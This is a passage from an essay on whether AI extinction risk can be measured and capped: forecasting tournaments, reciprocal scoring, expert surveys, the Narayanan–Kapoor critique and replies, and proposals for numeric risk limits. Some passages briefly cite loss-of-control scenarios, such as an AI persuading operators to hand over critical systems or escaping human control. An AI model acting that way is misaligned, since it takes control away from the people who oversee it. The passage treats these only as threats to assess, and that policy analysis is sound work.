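Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) concluded in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments suit this subject badly, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good stand-ins for the long-run outcome are hard to find. The organisers of the XPT therefore spent most of the prize money on rewarding arguments that persuaded others, correct forecasts of intermediate events such as a small pandemic, and correct predictions of what other participants would guess, as Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*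 describes.

### Paying forecasters to predict one another

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to reward forecasts on questions that nobody will ever be able to settle. The organiser recruits people with good forecasting records and splits them into two teams that cannot communicate. The organiser then pays each forecaster according to how close their answer comes to the other team's median. Forecasters who expect the other team to research the question carefully and without bias should expect its median to be near the truth, so their best guess at the median is their own best guess at the answer.

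Rewarding forecasters for agreeing with each other works only under certain assumptions. Karger and colleagues illustrate this with three forecasters who are asked how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can answer 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search or 500 million after serious modelling, and they win a prize only if all three agree. If all three answer 0, nobody gains by changing their answer alone, so laziness can be stable. It stops being stable if the forecasters know that one of them always works hard and everyone expects hard work to lead to the same answer.

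In a more general model, a forecaster cares about being right, with a weight of α, and about matching the others, with a weight of π that grows with the prize. She minimises the squared distances from both, so her best report is

*f* = (α × her estimate of the truth + π × her estimate of the others' average) / (α + π).

Karger and colleagues assume that everybody's information is unbiased. In that case, a forecaster's own estimate equals the average she expects from the others, and she reports what she believes. If she thinks the others are biased, the two estimates differ. For example, if she puts the risk of extinction at 10% but expects the others' average to be 1%, and π is three times α, she will report 3.25%. A larger prize would push her report closer to 1%.

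Karger and colleagues reply that a forecaster has little reason to expect bias from people with strong records. They also consider a forecaster who is tempted to ignore a fact because others might miss it. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the fact, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5%. Karger and colleagues suggest keeping the teams anonymous to prevent cheating.

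The researchers first tested the method on questions whose answers would soon be known. In June 2021 they asked 1,284 people recruited online to predict ten quantities for the end of that month, including Covid-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. They told one group that prizes would go to those closest to the truth, a second that prizes would go to those closest to a panel of superforecasters, and a third that prizes would be awarded by lottery. On the main measure, the first two groups were equally accurate and both did better than the lottery group. On a second measure, which used each person's full range of estimates, the group rewarded for accuracy did slightly better than the group rewarded for matching the panel.

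The experiment shows that people work about as hard to match a good panel's forecasts as to match the actual outcomes. It cannot show what happens when the panel is wrong, because a careful panel is unlikely to be far off about next month's oil price.

The second test came closer to the intended use. In the summer of 2020, Karger and colleagues asked two teams of proven forecasters how many Americans would die of Covid-19 that year and the next. They also asked how many would die under each of 13 policies or bundles of policies if the government adopted it immediately. Nobody can observe the deaths under a policy the government did not adopt, so each forecaster's bonus depended on the other team's median.

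The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for lives saved in 2020. They expected a bundle of a mask mandate, free masks and a strict three-week stay-at-home order to save the most lives, preventing over 40,000 deaths that year. Later research supported some of the ranking, such as the small effect of banning only large gatherings, but several studies found weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the teams had ranked as the best single policy. In an anonymous survey afterwards, seven of 19 forecasters admitted they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief, though they put the average difference at only 15%.

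People could check the forecasts of deaths without any new policy. The teams' pooled median for 2020 was 280,000, and the official count was just under 379,000. For 2021 the median was about 110,000, and almost 317,000 people had died by the end of September. The forecasters had excellent records and had studied the question for two weeks, and the method had worked as intended, yet deaths in 2021 were already nearly three times their median with three months to go. Agreement between independent teams shows that they reasoned alike from the same evidence, and they may all have made the same mistake.

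In the extinction tournament, the experts' median forecast was eight times the superforecasters', although both groups had access to the same arguments for months. Reciprocal scoring assumes that careful people will converge, and this gap is evidence against that assumption for AI. Some forecasts were also careless. One participant remembered people who gave an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050, which is incoherent.

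The forecasters who were best at predicting other people's forecasts, as measured by reciprocal scores, also gave the lowest probabilities of extinction from AI, with a median of 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters. The forum post *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* lists this as a reason to favour the tournament's low figures, because this skill may go together with accuracy. That can be checked for questions about the next few years, but for extinction by 2100, a high reciprocal score shows only that someone understands what other forecasters think.

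### How the short-term questions turned out

The tournament also contained questions that have since been answered. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews 38 of them, out of 172 in all. On four measures of AI progress, the results surprised both groups. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| Result in AI | Experts | Superforecasters |
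|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts were less wrong all four times, by a factor of two to four. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to one in their favour, but that treats the results as independent. The same rapid improvement in language models produced all four results, so the evidence favours the experts by a factor closer to two to four.

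On climate technology, the experts were further off than the superforecasters. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, compared with the superforecasters' $4.50 and an actual cost of $7.50. Over all the resolved questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both easily beat educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat two simple formulas, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The median of many participants' forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was still no evidence that it beat extending the trend.

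The most important result for extinction is that the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and any of their estimates of long-term risks. Participants who were more accurate about the near future did not have distinctive views about extinction. The comparison could have missed a modest relationship because there were so few questions, many of them about unlikely events or slow trends. The Institute says that short-term accuracy gives limited evidence "so far". More questions will resolve in 2030.

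The Institute has since set up a standing panel of experts to forecast AI progress. In 2026, the Institute reported that recent benchmark results suggested the panel's median expert was substantially underestimating that progress. In 2022, AI experts underestimated progress less than superforecasters did, but that gives little reason to think that experts now have the pace right.

### What a good record supports

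Anyone who defends a numeric limit as a claim about credences can draw support from these results. Forecasting skill exists, and people with a record of it do much better than people without one. Their credences also respond to evidence. In a follow-up question, superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225%, but at about 1% if someone develops AI with broadly human-level or transformative abilities by 2070. The limit allows 0.78%, so the arrival of such AI would change these forecasters' verdict from compliance to violation before anyone had died. That contradicts the claim that no observation could bear on compliance before the harm occurs.

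McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, in *Conditional Trees*, interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters to find questions whose answers would change their minds about AI risk. They collected 75 questions and estimated how informative each would be about human extinction. Suppose a person puts extinction at 3%, gives some warning sign a 20% chance of appearing by 2030, and would raise her forecast to 7% if it appeared. To be coherent, she must lower it to 2% if the sign does not appear, since 0.2 × 7% + 0.8 × 2% = 3%. Anyone can later check whether the sign appeared and whether she changed her forecast as she said she would.

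But nobody can score the 7% or the 2%. The 2030 question can show that she is good at predicting warning signs, but another forecaster with an equally good record could say that the same sign would move him from 0.3% to 0.4%. Even when the superforecasters assumed that human-level AI would arrive by 2070, their risk estimate was a third of the experts' median. Much of the disagreement was therefore about how dangerous advanced AI would be, not only when it would arrive, and the benchmark results are mainly evidence about timing.

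A forecasting record on checkable questions carries over best to questions that require the same knowledge and habits. A superforecaster knows how often wars spread or how quickly governments change policy, which helps in judging whether people would notice and stop a dangerous AI system. A record on geopolitical questions is little evidence of skill at judging whether a system more capable than its makers would want to harm them, a question with no past cases. AI experts know more about the systems, but their expertise is not in extinction either. Forty-two percent of the tournament's experts, compared with 9% of its superforecasters, had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement long concerned about such risks. The experts may have studied the question more closely, or people who already worried about it may have been more likely to take part.

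The wording of the question also greatly affects the estimates of people who have no practice with small probabilities. When the organisers surveyed the public, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% under one wording and one in 15 million under another that used different example probabilities and a different answer format. Forecasters are probably less affected, but nobody has a way to measure how much the wording influenced their 0.38% estimate.

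The calibrated-credence defence therefore shows that a probability of extinction can be better or worse supported, and it justifies ignoring figures from people who forecast badly on everything else, but it does not select a figure. Two groups with nearly equal forecasting records disagree about whether the world is within the limit, so their records give no reason to side with either. A regulator could name a panel in advance and use its median, but the choice of panel would largely determine the verdict.

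### Risk experts without a forecasting record

Other studies don't rely on track records. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) consulted 272 AI experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. For each of 24 kinds of risk, the experts who knew that field divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the period to 2030.

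The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome if companies and governments carry on as they are. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as weapons development or deception. With practical, cost-effective precautions, that figure fell only to 12%, and every risk stayed above 5%. A chance of 21.5% over five years is about 4.7% a year, or 470 times an annual limit of one in 10,000.

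The Delphi figures differ from the tournament's mostly because the two studies defined catastrophe differently. Saeri and colleagues counted any event that caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable damage to something like democracy, while the tournament's threshold was about 800 million deaths. They describe their figures as summaries of belief, and it would be a mistake to treat them as measurements. They warn that their participants are specialists in AI risk, not forecasters with a record of accuracy, that people who volunteer for such surveys may worry more than most, and that rating one's own field may inflate the answer. They also cite the tournament's estimate of extinction from AI as roughly 3%, which was the AI experts' median, and omit the superforecasters' 0.38%.

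Unlike forecasts of extinction, the Delphi figures can be compared with events, since people will be around in 2030 to do so. The probabilities add up to an expected total of at least two risks out of 24 turning catastrophic by then, whether or not the risks are connected. It is less clear how much five years without a catastrophe would count against the experts. Their figures would make such a period at most 11% likely if the risks were independent, but as much as 78% likely if the same few disasters lay behind all the categories. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the chance of at least one catastrophe, which is needed to work out how surprised the panel should be.

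## The 2024 case against extinction probabilities in policy, and the replies

When two groups with nearly equal forecasting records disagree about extinction by a factor of eight, a government might reasonably ignore both, as Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) recommend in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. The two Princeton computer scientists object to governments using extinction forecasts to justify burdensome restrictions. They accept such forecasting as research or as an aid to private decisions, and they largely accept that people can sensibly give probabilities to unique events. But they think a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Officials who act on a probability must therefore be able to explain it to the people they restrict, such as companies that would have to stop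 releasing open AI models.

### Three ways to justify a number

A forecaster who wants to convince a sceptic of a probability can point to similar past cases, deduce the probability from a theory, or ask the sceptic to trust the forecaster's judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these works for extinction from AI.

Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and choosing a different set of drivers might change the estimate by 20%. The choice of comparison matters more in politics. When Greece seemed likely to leave the euro in 2015, a forecaster could have compared it with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced currency conversions. For AI, people have suggested the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that no event has a single correct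 reference class, or set of comparable cases, but they think these comparisons provide no evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

A theory can sometimes make up for missing cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact large enough to end civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small ones and know how frequency falls as energy rises. Data from nuclear tests help to show how much dust would darken the sky and ruin agriculture. The closest equivalent for AI is a set of estimates of the computing power that human-level AI would need. These assume it would need about as much as the human brain, and they do not address loss of control. *Dark Speculation* (2025) points out a more basic difficulty. The standard way of assigning probabilities requires a list of possible events, and nobody has yet imagined some of the harms that frontier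 AI might cause.

In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal uses terrorism to show that plenty of data cannot replace a theory either. Researchers have compiled data on more than 13,000 attacks over 50 years, and the death tolls closely follow a power law. Extrapolating that power law to the death of every human gives a three in a billion chance that terrorists will cause extinction in the next 50 years. But the pattern would have to hold for seven orders of magnitude beyond the data, and a slight downward curve could make the probability 1,000 times lower. Asteroid researchers also extrapolate, but physics gives them reasons to expect the pattern to continue.

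The remaining basis for a probability is the forecaster's own judgment, and Narayanan and Kapoor call such subjective probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers". They argue that forecasters still need past cases or a theory, and that stating a subjective probability only lets them avoid explaining which they used. They found few quantitative models and a good deal of ordinary speculation in the reasons that participants in the extinction tournament gave. For example, participants suggested that an AI might persuade the people who run critical systems to hand over control, or cool the planet because computers run faster in the cold.

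The strongest case for treating a numeric risk figure as a judgment is that experts turn vague fears into exact-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague impressions. Lina Khan, who chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the probability of an AI catastrophe at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor say they would want a figure about a thousand times lower, or roughly one in 7,000, before using that label, so they too find a number useful for expressing their view.

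Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism applies more to the estimate than to the limit. A limit of one in 10,000 is openly a judgment about how much risk people should tolerate. The estimate that a regulator compares with it is also a judgment, but it looks like a measurement. Aven (2007), in *On the Ethical Justification for the Use of Risk Acceptance Criteria*, argues that such limits depend on critical assumptions, including that people can measure risk accurately. A judgment can still be useful without accurate measurement if good reasons support it, as they did for the Shuttle engineers' estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor show that the reasons for extinction estimates are weak, and that readers can't tell from the numbers how weak they are.

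### Two forecasters and a trillion questions

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record does not vindicate a forecaster who cannot explain an estimate of a rare danger, because no feasible record would expose someone who exaggerates such dangers. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who answer different sets of questions. The true probabilities in each set are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and both forecasters know them all. F always reports the true probability. G does too, except that G reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower. Narayanan and Kapoor ask how many questions each must answer before F has a 95% chance of the better average score.

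F and G differ only when the true probability is below 1%, which happens on one question in 100. Let ε be G's floor of 0.01. F's average advantage over all questions is on the order of ε² with the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and ε³ with the Brier score. The scores also vary by luck, with a variance of about 0.1 per question. To make the luck small compared with the advantage, each forecaster needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ questions, or 100 million, with the logarithmic score, and 1/ε⁶, or a trillion, with the Brier score. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the exaggeration is "simply empirically undetectable".

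They left out the constants, and the following arithmetic is not theirs. With the constants included, F's advantage is about ε²/4 with the logarithmic score and ε³/3 with the Brier score. For F to have a 95% chance of coming out ahead, the number of questions must be about 2.7 times the variance of the difference in scores, divided by the square of the advantage. That is about two billion questions with the logarithmic score and two trillion with the Brier score, which makes their case look even stronger.

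But the result depends on F and G answering different questions, because almost all the luck comes from one of them happening to draw a favorable set. If they answer the same questions, their scores are identical on 99 out of 100, and that luck cancels. With the logarithmic score, F's average advantage is still 0.000025, but the variance of the difference between their scores falls from about 0.5 to about 0.000025. The number of questions needed is then 2.7 divided by 0.000025, or about 108,000, and G exaggerates on only about 1,080 of them.

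| Score | Narayanan and Kapoor's estimate | Different questions, with constants | Same questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 100 million | 2 billion | 110,000 |
| Brier | 1 trillion | 2 trillion | 80,000 |

A simpler test, which needs no second forecaster, is to collect the events to which one person gave 1% and count how many happen. If the true rate were 1%, the chance that none of 300 independent events occurs would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%, so seeing none is evidence of exaggeration at the usual 5% level. This test would often miss G's exaggeration, because the true probabilities behind G's 1% answers average 0.5%, and at that rate there is only a 22% chance that none of the 300 events occurs. But Narayanan and Kapoor are most worried about someone who says 1% when the truth is one in a million, and the test would catch that person 99.97% of the time.

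The test would catch an error that titotal calls humility bias. Someone who knows little about volcanoes may feel it would be arrogant to put the chance of a Yellowstone supervolcano eruption in the next 50 years below 5%, though the scientific estimate is about one in 14,000. If that person gives at least a 5% chance to each of 59 independent events and none of them happens, the record is evidence that their estimates are too high.

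The test becomes impractical at lower probabilities. For a forecaster who gives one in 10,000, the test needs about 30,000 independent events, as in the surgeons' formula. A record can therefore show that someone rounds every remote danger up to 1%, but it can hardly show whether someone who says one in 10,000 should have said one in a million.

Another of their arguments holds up. If someone claimed without support that aliens will land within a year, an excellent record of forecasting elections would not make the claim more believable. Likewise, a record on coups and volcanoes shows how well a forecaster estimates small probabilities, but not whether they understand AI.

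### Numbers as accountable statements

Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting website Metaculus, replied to the essay within weeks. In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024), she argues that everyone who discusses AI policy makes forecasts, including people who avoid numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, and they recommend policies that suit a range of possible estimates. Hickman asks how much the risk would increase and what range they mean. She thinks people can appear to agree when they use words like "negligible" but mean very different things, and that people who give a number commit themselves to a definite claim.

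Her example of a useful forecast is Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Metaculus opened a question about it on 11 December 2021, and four days later the site's forecasters collectively gave it 34%. The figure was 45% by 28 January and jumped to 70% on 11 February, two days after Al Jazeera published an article headlined "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". The invasion began on 24 February. This is only one question, and a site that asks many will sometimes look prescient by chance, but the changing figure was easier to use than conflicting articles. The question was also settled within 11 weeks, whereas a forecast of extinction by 2100 offers no similar chance to check it, so its author is less accountable.

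That weaker sense still has some value, as another of Hickman's examples unintentionally shows. She imagines someone who estimates a one-in-a-million chance of extinction from AI and a 1% chance of an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day. After such an attack, this person would raise their extinction estimate to one in 1,000. But a 1% chance of the attack multiplied by a one-in-1,000 chance of extinction after it is one in 100,000, ten times the person's original total. Nobody could have caught this contradiction if the person had instead said "extremely unlikely", "unlikely" and "more worried".

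The podcast Doom Debates, in *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy* (2024), accused Narayanan and Kapoor of misunderstanding the basics of Bayesian epistemology. The charge would be fair if they denied that unique events can have probabilities, but they accept that such events can. They are asking whose credence a government should act on, and Bayes' rule does not settle that because it governs how a person should revise a credence.

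### Who has to justify the estimate

One reader commented under the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, then nobody can say with confidence that restrictions would make it worse. The reader agreed that policies should do some good even if the risk is negligible, and asked whether they shouldn't also do some good if it is high.

Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately discuss only reasons why forecasters might exaggerate the risk, such as the tendency of people who fear AI to join the field, and set aside reasons for underestimating it. They explain that advocates are using high estimates to call for restrictions on freedom, so they have to defend those estimates. They add that low estimates would deserve the same scrutiny if people ever used them to justify restrictive policies.

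Under a numeric limit of one in 10,000, a developer that wants to release a model has to claim that the risk is lower than that, and the people exposed to the risk are entitled to ask why they should believe it. The developer has no more past cases or theory to draw on than a forecaster who gives a high estimate. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, no developer can currently show that it meets the limit. The limit would then stop releases if developers had to prove compliance, and would never stop one if the government had to prove a breach. Their argument cannot settle which rule to adopt, because it rests on a presumption in favour of liberty, which both the developer and the public can claim.

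A forecasting record is more useful for catching a developer that understates risk than one that overstates it. Suppose a developer's assessors give a one in 10,000 chance to each of 300 independent lesser events, such as a particular safeguard failing in a particular week, when the true chance is one in 100. The probability that at least one event happens is 95%, whereas it would be 3% if the assessors were right. A few hundred forecasts can therefore expose a hundredfold understatement.

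Another commenter argued that AI risk estimates lack a baseline. Asteroid researchers can state the risk without human intervention, and climate researchers can compare policies with a future in which nobody cuts emissions. But a company that makes its AI system do what users want is improving the product and doing safety work at the same time. The commenter concluded that the probabilistic approach is useless for AI. That goes too far, since a limit can apply to a developer's actual plan, including its safeguards. But whoever sets the limit has to specify what the estimate may assume about everybody else. In the Delphi study, assuming cost-effective precautions nearly halved the experts' highest figure.

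### Reporting how well founded a number is

Narayanan and Kapoor cite one attempt to separate a probability from the quality of the reasons behind it. The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman and the economist Richard Zeckhauser, in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, study intelligence analysts, who often attach a vague "low", "moderate" or "high" confidence to their judgments. A 50% forecast for an election may come from a rigorous study showing an even race, or from someone who knows nothing about the candidates. Friedman and Zeckhauser divide confidence into three parts:

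- Reliability of the available evidence, meaning how little the judgment depends on what the analyst believed beforehand.
- Range of reasonable opinion, meaning how narrow the set of defensible estimates is.
- Responsiveness to new information, meaning how much the estimate is likely to change with further study. The less it would change, the higher the confidence.

Decisions can depend on these as well as on the probability. In 2007 the CIA was virtually certain that a building in Syria was part of a weapons programme, but it had found no other parts of the programme and reported low confidence. President Bush decided not to strike. When the CIA first suspected in 2010 that Osama bin Laden was in Abbottabad, President Obama asked for more intelligence. By the next spring the analysts could find no way to learn more, and he ordered the raid, though the head of the bin Laden team put the chance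 that he was there at 95% and the agency's deputy director put it at 60%.

Friedman and Zeckhauser also ran an experiment in which 223 national security professionals judged cases such as a hostage rescue. Each kind of confidence influenced their judgments separately. Because the respondents read short summaries of hypothetical cases, the result mainly shows that people can tell the kinds of confidence apart.

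Narayanan and Kapoor think extinction forecasts do badly on evidence and on the range of opinion. Responsiveness is harder to judge. Few participants in the extinction tournament changed their minds, which would count as high confidence by that measure, but they kept their views only because no available evidence could persuade them otherwise.

A range of probabilities need not prevent a comparison with a limit. In *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that one can always condense the range into a single figure. Suppose the assessor whose honest range for the yearly risk ran from one in 100,000 to one in 100 spreads their belief evenly over the orders of magnitude. Their average is then about one in 700, well above a limit of one in 10,000. If they instead considered only the two ends of the range, they could put no more than about 0.9% of their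 belief on the upper end without exceeding the limit.

A regulator could instead test one end of the range. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) notes that cautious assessors can use an upper confidence bound on a harm's probability, and those who want to avoid needless regulation can use a lower one. For the spread of belief above, the 95th percentile is about one in 140 and the 5th percentile about one in 71,000, so the same assessor's estimate fails the limit at the upper bound and passes at the lower one. A limit that lets the developer choose the bound is therefore much looser than it looks.

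Terje Aven, a risk scientist at the University of Stavanger, would accompany every probability with a judgment about the knowledge behind it. Aven (2019), in *Representing and expressing uncertainties and risk in a scientific context*, writes a probability as P(A|K), the probability of event A given background knowledge K. He rejects the betting definition of credence because it mixes uncertainty with how much the bettor values the money. He instead compares probabilities with drawing a ball from an urn, which also works for extinction. Giving an event a probability of one in 10,000 then means having the same degree of belief in it as in randomly drawing the only red ball from an urn of 10,000.

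Aven proposes that a food be considered safe if the probabilities of harm are small enough and the knowledge supporting them is strong enough. He judges the strength of that knowledge by whether the assumptions are reasonable, how much reliable data there is, whether experts from different schools agree, how well people understand the phenomena, and how thoroughly all of this knowledge has been examined. He also asks whether the analysts assessed the risk that their assumptions are wrong, and whether they brought in outsiders to look for gaps.

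An assessment can be good even if the knowledge behind it is rated weak. Wilson and colleagues point out that a careful assessment with little data may be better than one with more data that is less open about its assumptions. If a weak rating counted against an assessment, developers subject to a limit would have a reason to hide how little they know. Analysts also disagree about what makes an assessment scientific. The Society for Risk Analysis (2015) offers reliability as one criterion, meaning that repeating the analysis gives the same result, and the two groups in the extinction tournament would not meet it.

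### Belief and plausibility

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Andrew Lohn (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) proposes including a measure of ignorance in the estimate itself. He gives the example of a six-sided die of which you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. At least one side has a star, so your Belief that a star will come up is 1/6. At most four sides have one, so the Plausibility of a star is 4/6. The gap between Belief and Plausibility measures what you do not know. If you guess that the hidden sides resemble the ones you saw, your probability is 1/3.

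Lohn writes such a state of knowledge as three numbers that add up to one: certainty that the catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it will not (N) and ignorance (I). Belief equals C, Plausibility equals C + I, and the probability is C/(C + N). An expert who gives a 25% chance of extinction might mean [C, N, I] = [0.25, 0.75, 0], with no ignorance, or [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], with almost total ignorance. In one study, sceptics put the risk at 0.1% and a concerned group put it at 25%. Lohn shows that both groups could have the same Belief, 0.05%, and disagree only about the evidence against a catastrophe and how much remains unknown, but nobody asked them the questions needed to check this.

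Combining experts' estimates requires further choices. Suppose one expert is 15% certain of a catastrophe and another is 20% certain, and their evidence is independent. The table gives Lohn's results for different treatments of the remaining 85% and 80%, and for two rules for handling conflict between them. Dempster's rule rescales the parts on which the experts agree so that they add up to one, and Yager's rule counts conflict as ignorance.

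| What the remainder means | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either | 32% | 100% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager | 3% | 32% |

Lohn acknowledges that such varied results are an important shortcoming and that Belief and Plausibility, like probability, "attempt to quantify the unknowable". Even so, asking experts how strong the evidence is on each side, as he recommends, takes little effort and would show whether two people who disagree about the probability also disagree about the evidence.

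### Writing a limit in these terms

A limit on Belief alone would be a mistake, because a developer that had studied nothing would have the triplet [0, 0, 1], a Belief of zero, and would pass. A limit on Plausibility would be too strict. Ignorance counts toward Plausibility, so keeping it below one in 10,000 requires being more than 99.99% certain that no catastrophe will happen. Collider physicists might claim that much certainty, but no AI developer honestly could, so such a limit would amount to a ban.

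Aven's rule avoids both problems. A regulator could require a probability below one in 10,000 and also strong supporting knowledge. An inspector could check parts of the second condition, such as whether the developer listed its assumptions and let outsiders look for gaps. Somebody would still have to judge whether the knowledge is strong, and a sympathetic panel might judge generously. For extinction from AI, though, the knowledge would clearly be too weak at present, because experts from different schools disagree by large factors, there are no reliable data on the outcome, and nobody understands the relevant behaviour of future systems well.

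An estimate below one in 10,000 with weak support would then count as neither compliance nor violation. A regulator that adopted this rule would have to decide beforehand what happens to the model in that case. Friedman and Zeckhauser's third kind of confidence offers some guidance. If a few more months of testing could change the estimate, the regulator has a good reason to wait, as Obama did in 2010. If no feasible test could change it, waiting has drawbacks and teaches the regulator nothing, so it has to weigh the possible harm against the lost benefits without a defensible estimate.

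## Numeric limits for frontier AI as commitments

A company or regulator can commit in advance to a numeric limit, just as it can decide in advance what to do about a badly supported estimate. Committing to a limit requires a specific number, but few of the people who want a limit on AI risk have named one.

### Who has proposed a number

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, president of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, gives the strictest figure. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), he reasons that if people accept a one in ten million chance per year of a nuclear meltdown, the acceptable chance of human extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. He concludes that AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow.

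Russell gives a time period for the meltdown limit but none for the extinction limit, which makes a large difference to how far an estimated risk exceeds it. The same article reports that Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at 10%. If Russell's limit covers the whole future, 10% exceeds it by a factor of ten million to 100 million. Russell himself gives a factor of 100,000 to a million, which corresponds to a risk of one in 1,000. That is roughly the yearly risk if the 10% is spread over a century, so he probably had a yearly limit in mind.

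Russell's meltdown limit is also much stricter than the American regulatory goal of at most one damaged core in 10,000 reactor-years. He makes his extinction limit 10 to 100 times stricter still. Applying the same margin to the American goal would give an extinction limit of one in 100,000 to one in a million per year. He also told NDTV that governments should set an acceptable level of risk for each type of consequence, so the extinction limit would be one of several.

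News Sniffer's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* reports that the physicist Max Tegmark, who studied collider risks with Bostrom, and three of his students want AI companies to calculate the "Compton constant", the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control. The name refers to Arthur Compton's calculation before the first atomic bomb test. The article gives Compton's figure as slightly less than one in three million, but Kent, citing the 1959 interview, gives three in a million, about nine times as high.

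An estimate alone does not limit risk. According to PC Gamer, Tegmark's own calculations gave a 90% chance that a highly advanced AI could threaten humanity. A company that published the same figure would have done what he asks. He hopes that if several companies agreed on a standard calculation, there would be political pressure to act on the results.

*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* reports that regulators in other industries have mostly copied their limits from one another. The acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion. The Dutch limit for nuclear plants allows a one in 100,000 yearly chance of an accident that kills ten people, and becomes 100 times stricter with each tenfold increase in deaths. Extending this rule to eight billion deaths gives a limit of about 2 × 10⁻²³ per year, close to the 10⁻²² that Kent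 derived for colliders. A limit of one in 10,000 per year on extinction is ten times looser than the Dutch limit for an accident that kills ten people.

Copying another industry's limit may not suit AI. Koessler and colleagues think AI may need its own cost-benefit analysis, because its benefits may be unlike any other industry's. Shipping regulators have tried something similar, calculating aviation's benefit per death, with company revenue as the measure of benefit, and applying that ratio to ships. For AI, revenue would leave out many benefits, such as fundamental scientific advances.

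### What the limit counts

A limit also needs a definition of the event. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains that when people quote a "p(doom)", their probability of disaster from AI, some mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society.

"Catastrophe" is just as vague. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, notes in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) that AI developers share no numerical definition of severe harm. Britain's National Risk Register calls an event catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people. The Delphi study of AI experts set the threshold at a million deaths, and the extinction tournament at about 800 million. If AI had a one in 20,000 chance each year of killing 800 million people, it would meet a yearly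 limit of one in 10,000 under the tournament's definition, but it could easily exceed that limit under the British one, which also counts much smaller disasters.

The unit of exposure matters even more. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* illustrates this with a forecast of a 40% chance of rain. If the 40% applies to the whole day, the day may well stay dry, but if it applies to each minute, rain at some point is almost certain. Similarly, the chance that one interaction with an AI system causes harm may be tiny while the chance that at least one interaction causes harm during the year is high.

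Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot handles a billion conversations a day, each with an independent one in a trillion chance of enabling a catastrophe. The developer could truthfully report a risk per conversation 100 million times smaller than one in 10,000. But over a year's 365 billion conversations, the probability of a catastrophe would be about 31%, more than 3,000 times a limit of one in 10,000 per year. To meet that limit, the chance per conversation would have to be below about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶. If some of the conversations depended on one another, the yearly probability would be lower, but the risk per conversation would not be enough to calculate how much lower.

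A company allowed to choose its own definition can pick the one that makes its risk look smallest, which the paper calls "risk hacking". It can also treat any harm absent from its data as having zero probability, which gives it a reason to collect little data. The paper recommends asking for estimates under several definitions. That would expose the chatbot's developer, because its two figures would differ so much.

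Koessler and colleagues list further choices in setting a limit. Counting only harm within 12 months would fit the business year but leave out a biological weapon that takes several years to develop. Whoever sets the limit must also decide how many dangers it covers. American launch regulators used to allow a risk of 30 in a million from each of explosive debris, toxic gas and blast. They then replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, which kept the total about the same. If a limit of one in 10,000 per year covers every AI catastrophe and is split evenly among biological attacks, cyberattacks and loss of control, each danger gets about one in 30,000. If five developers also share the limit equally, each gets about one in 150,000 for each danger.

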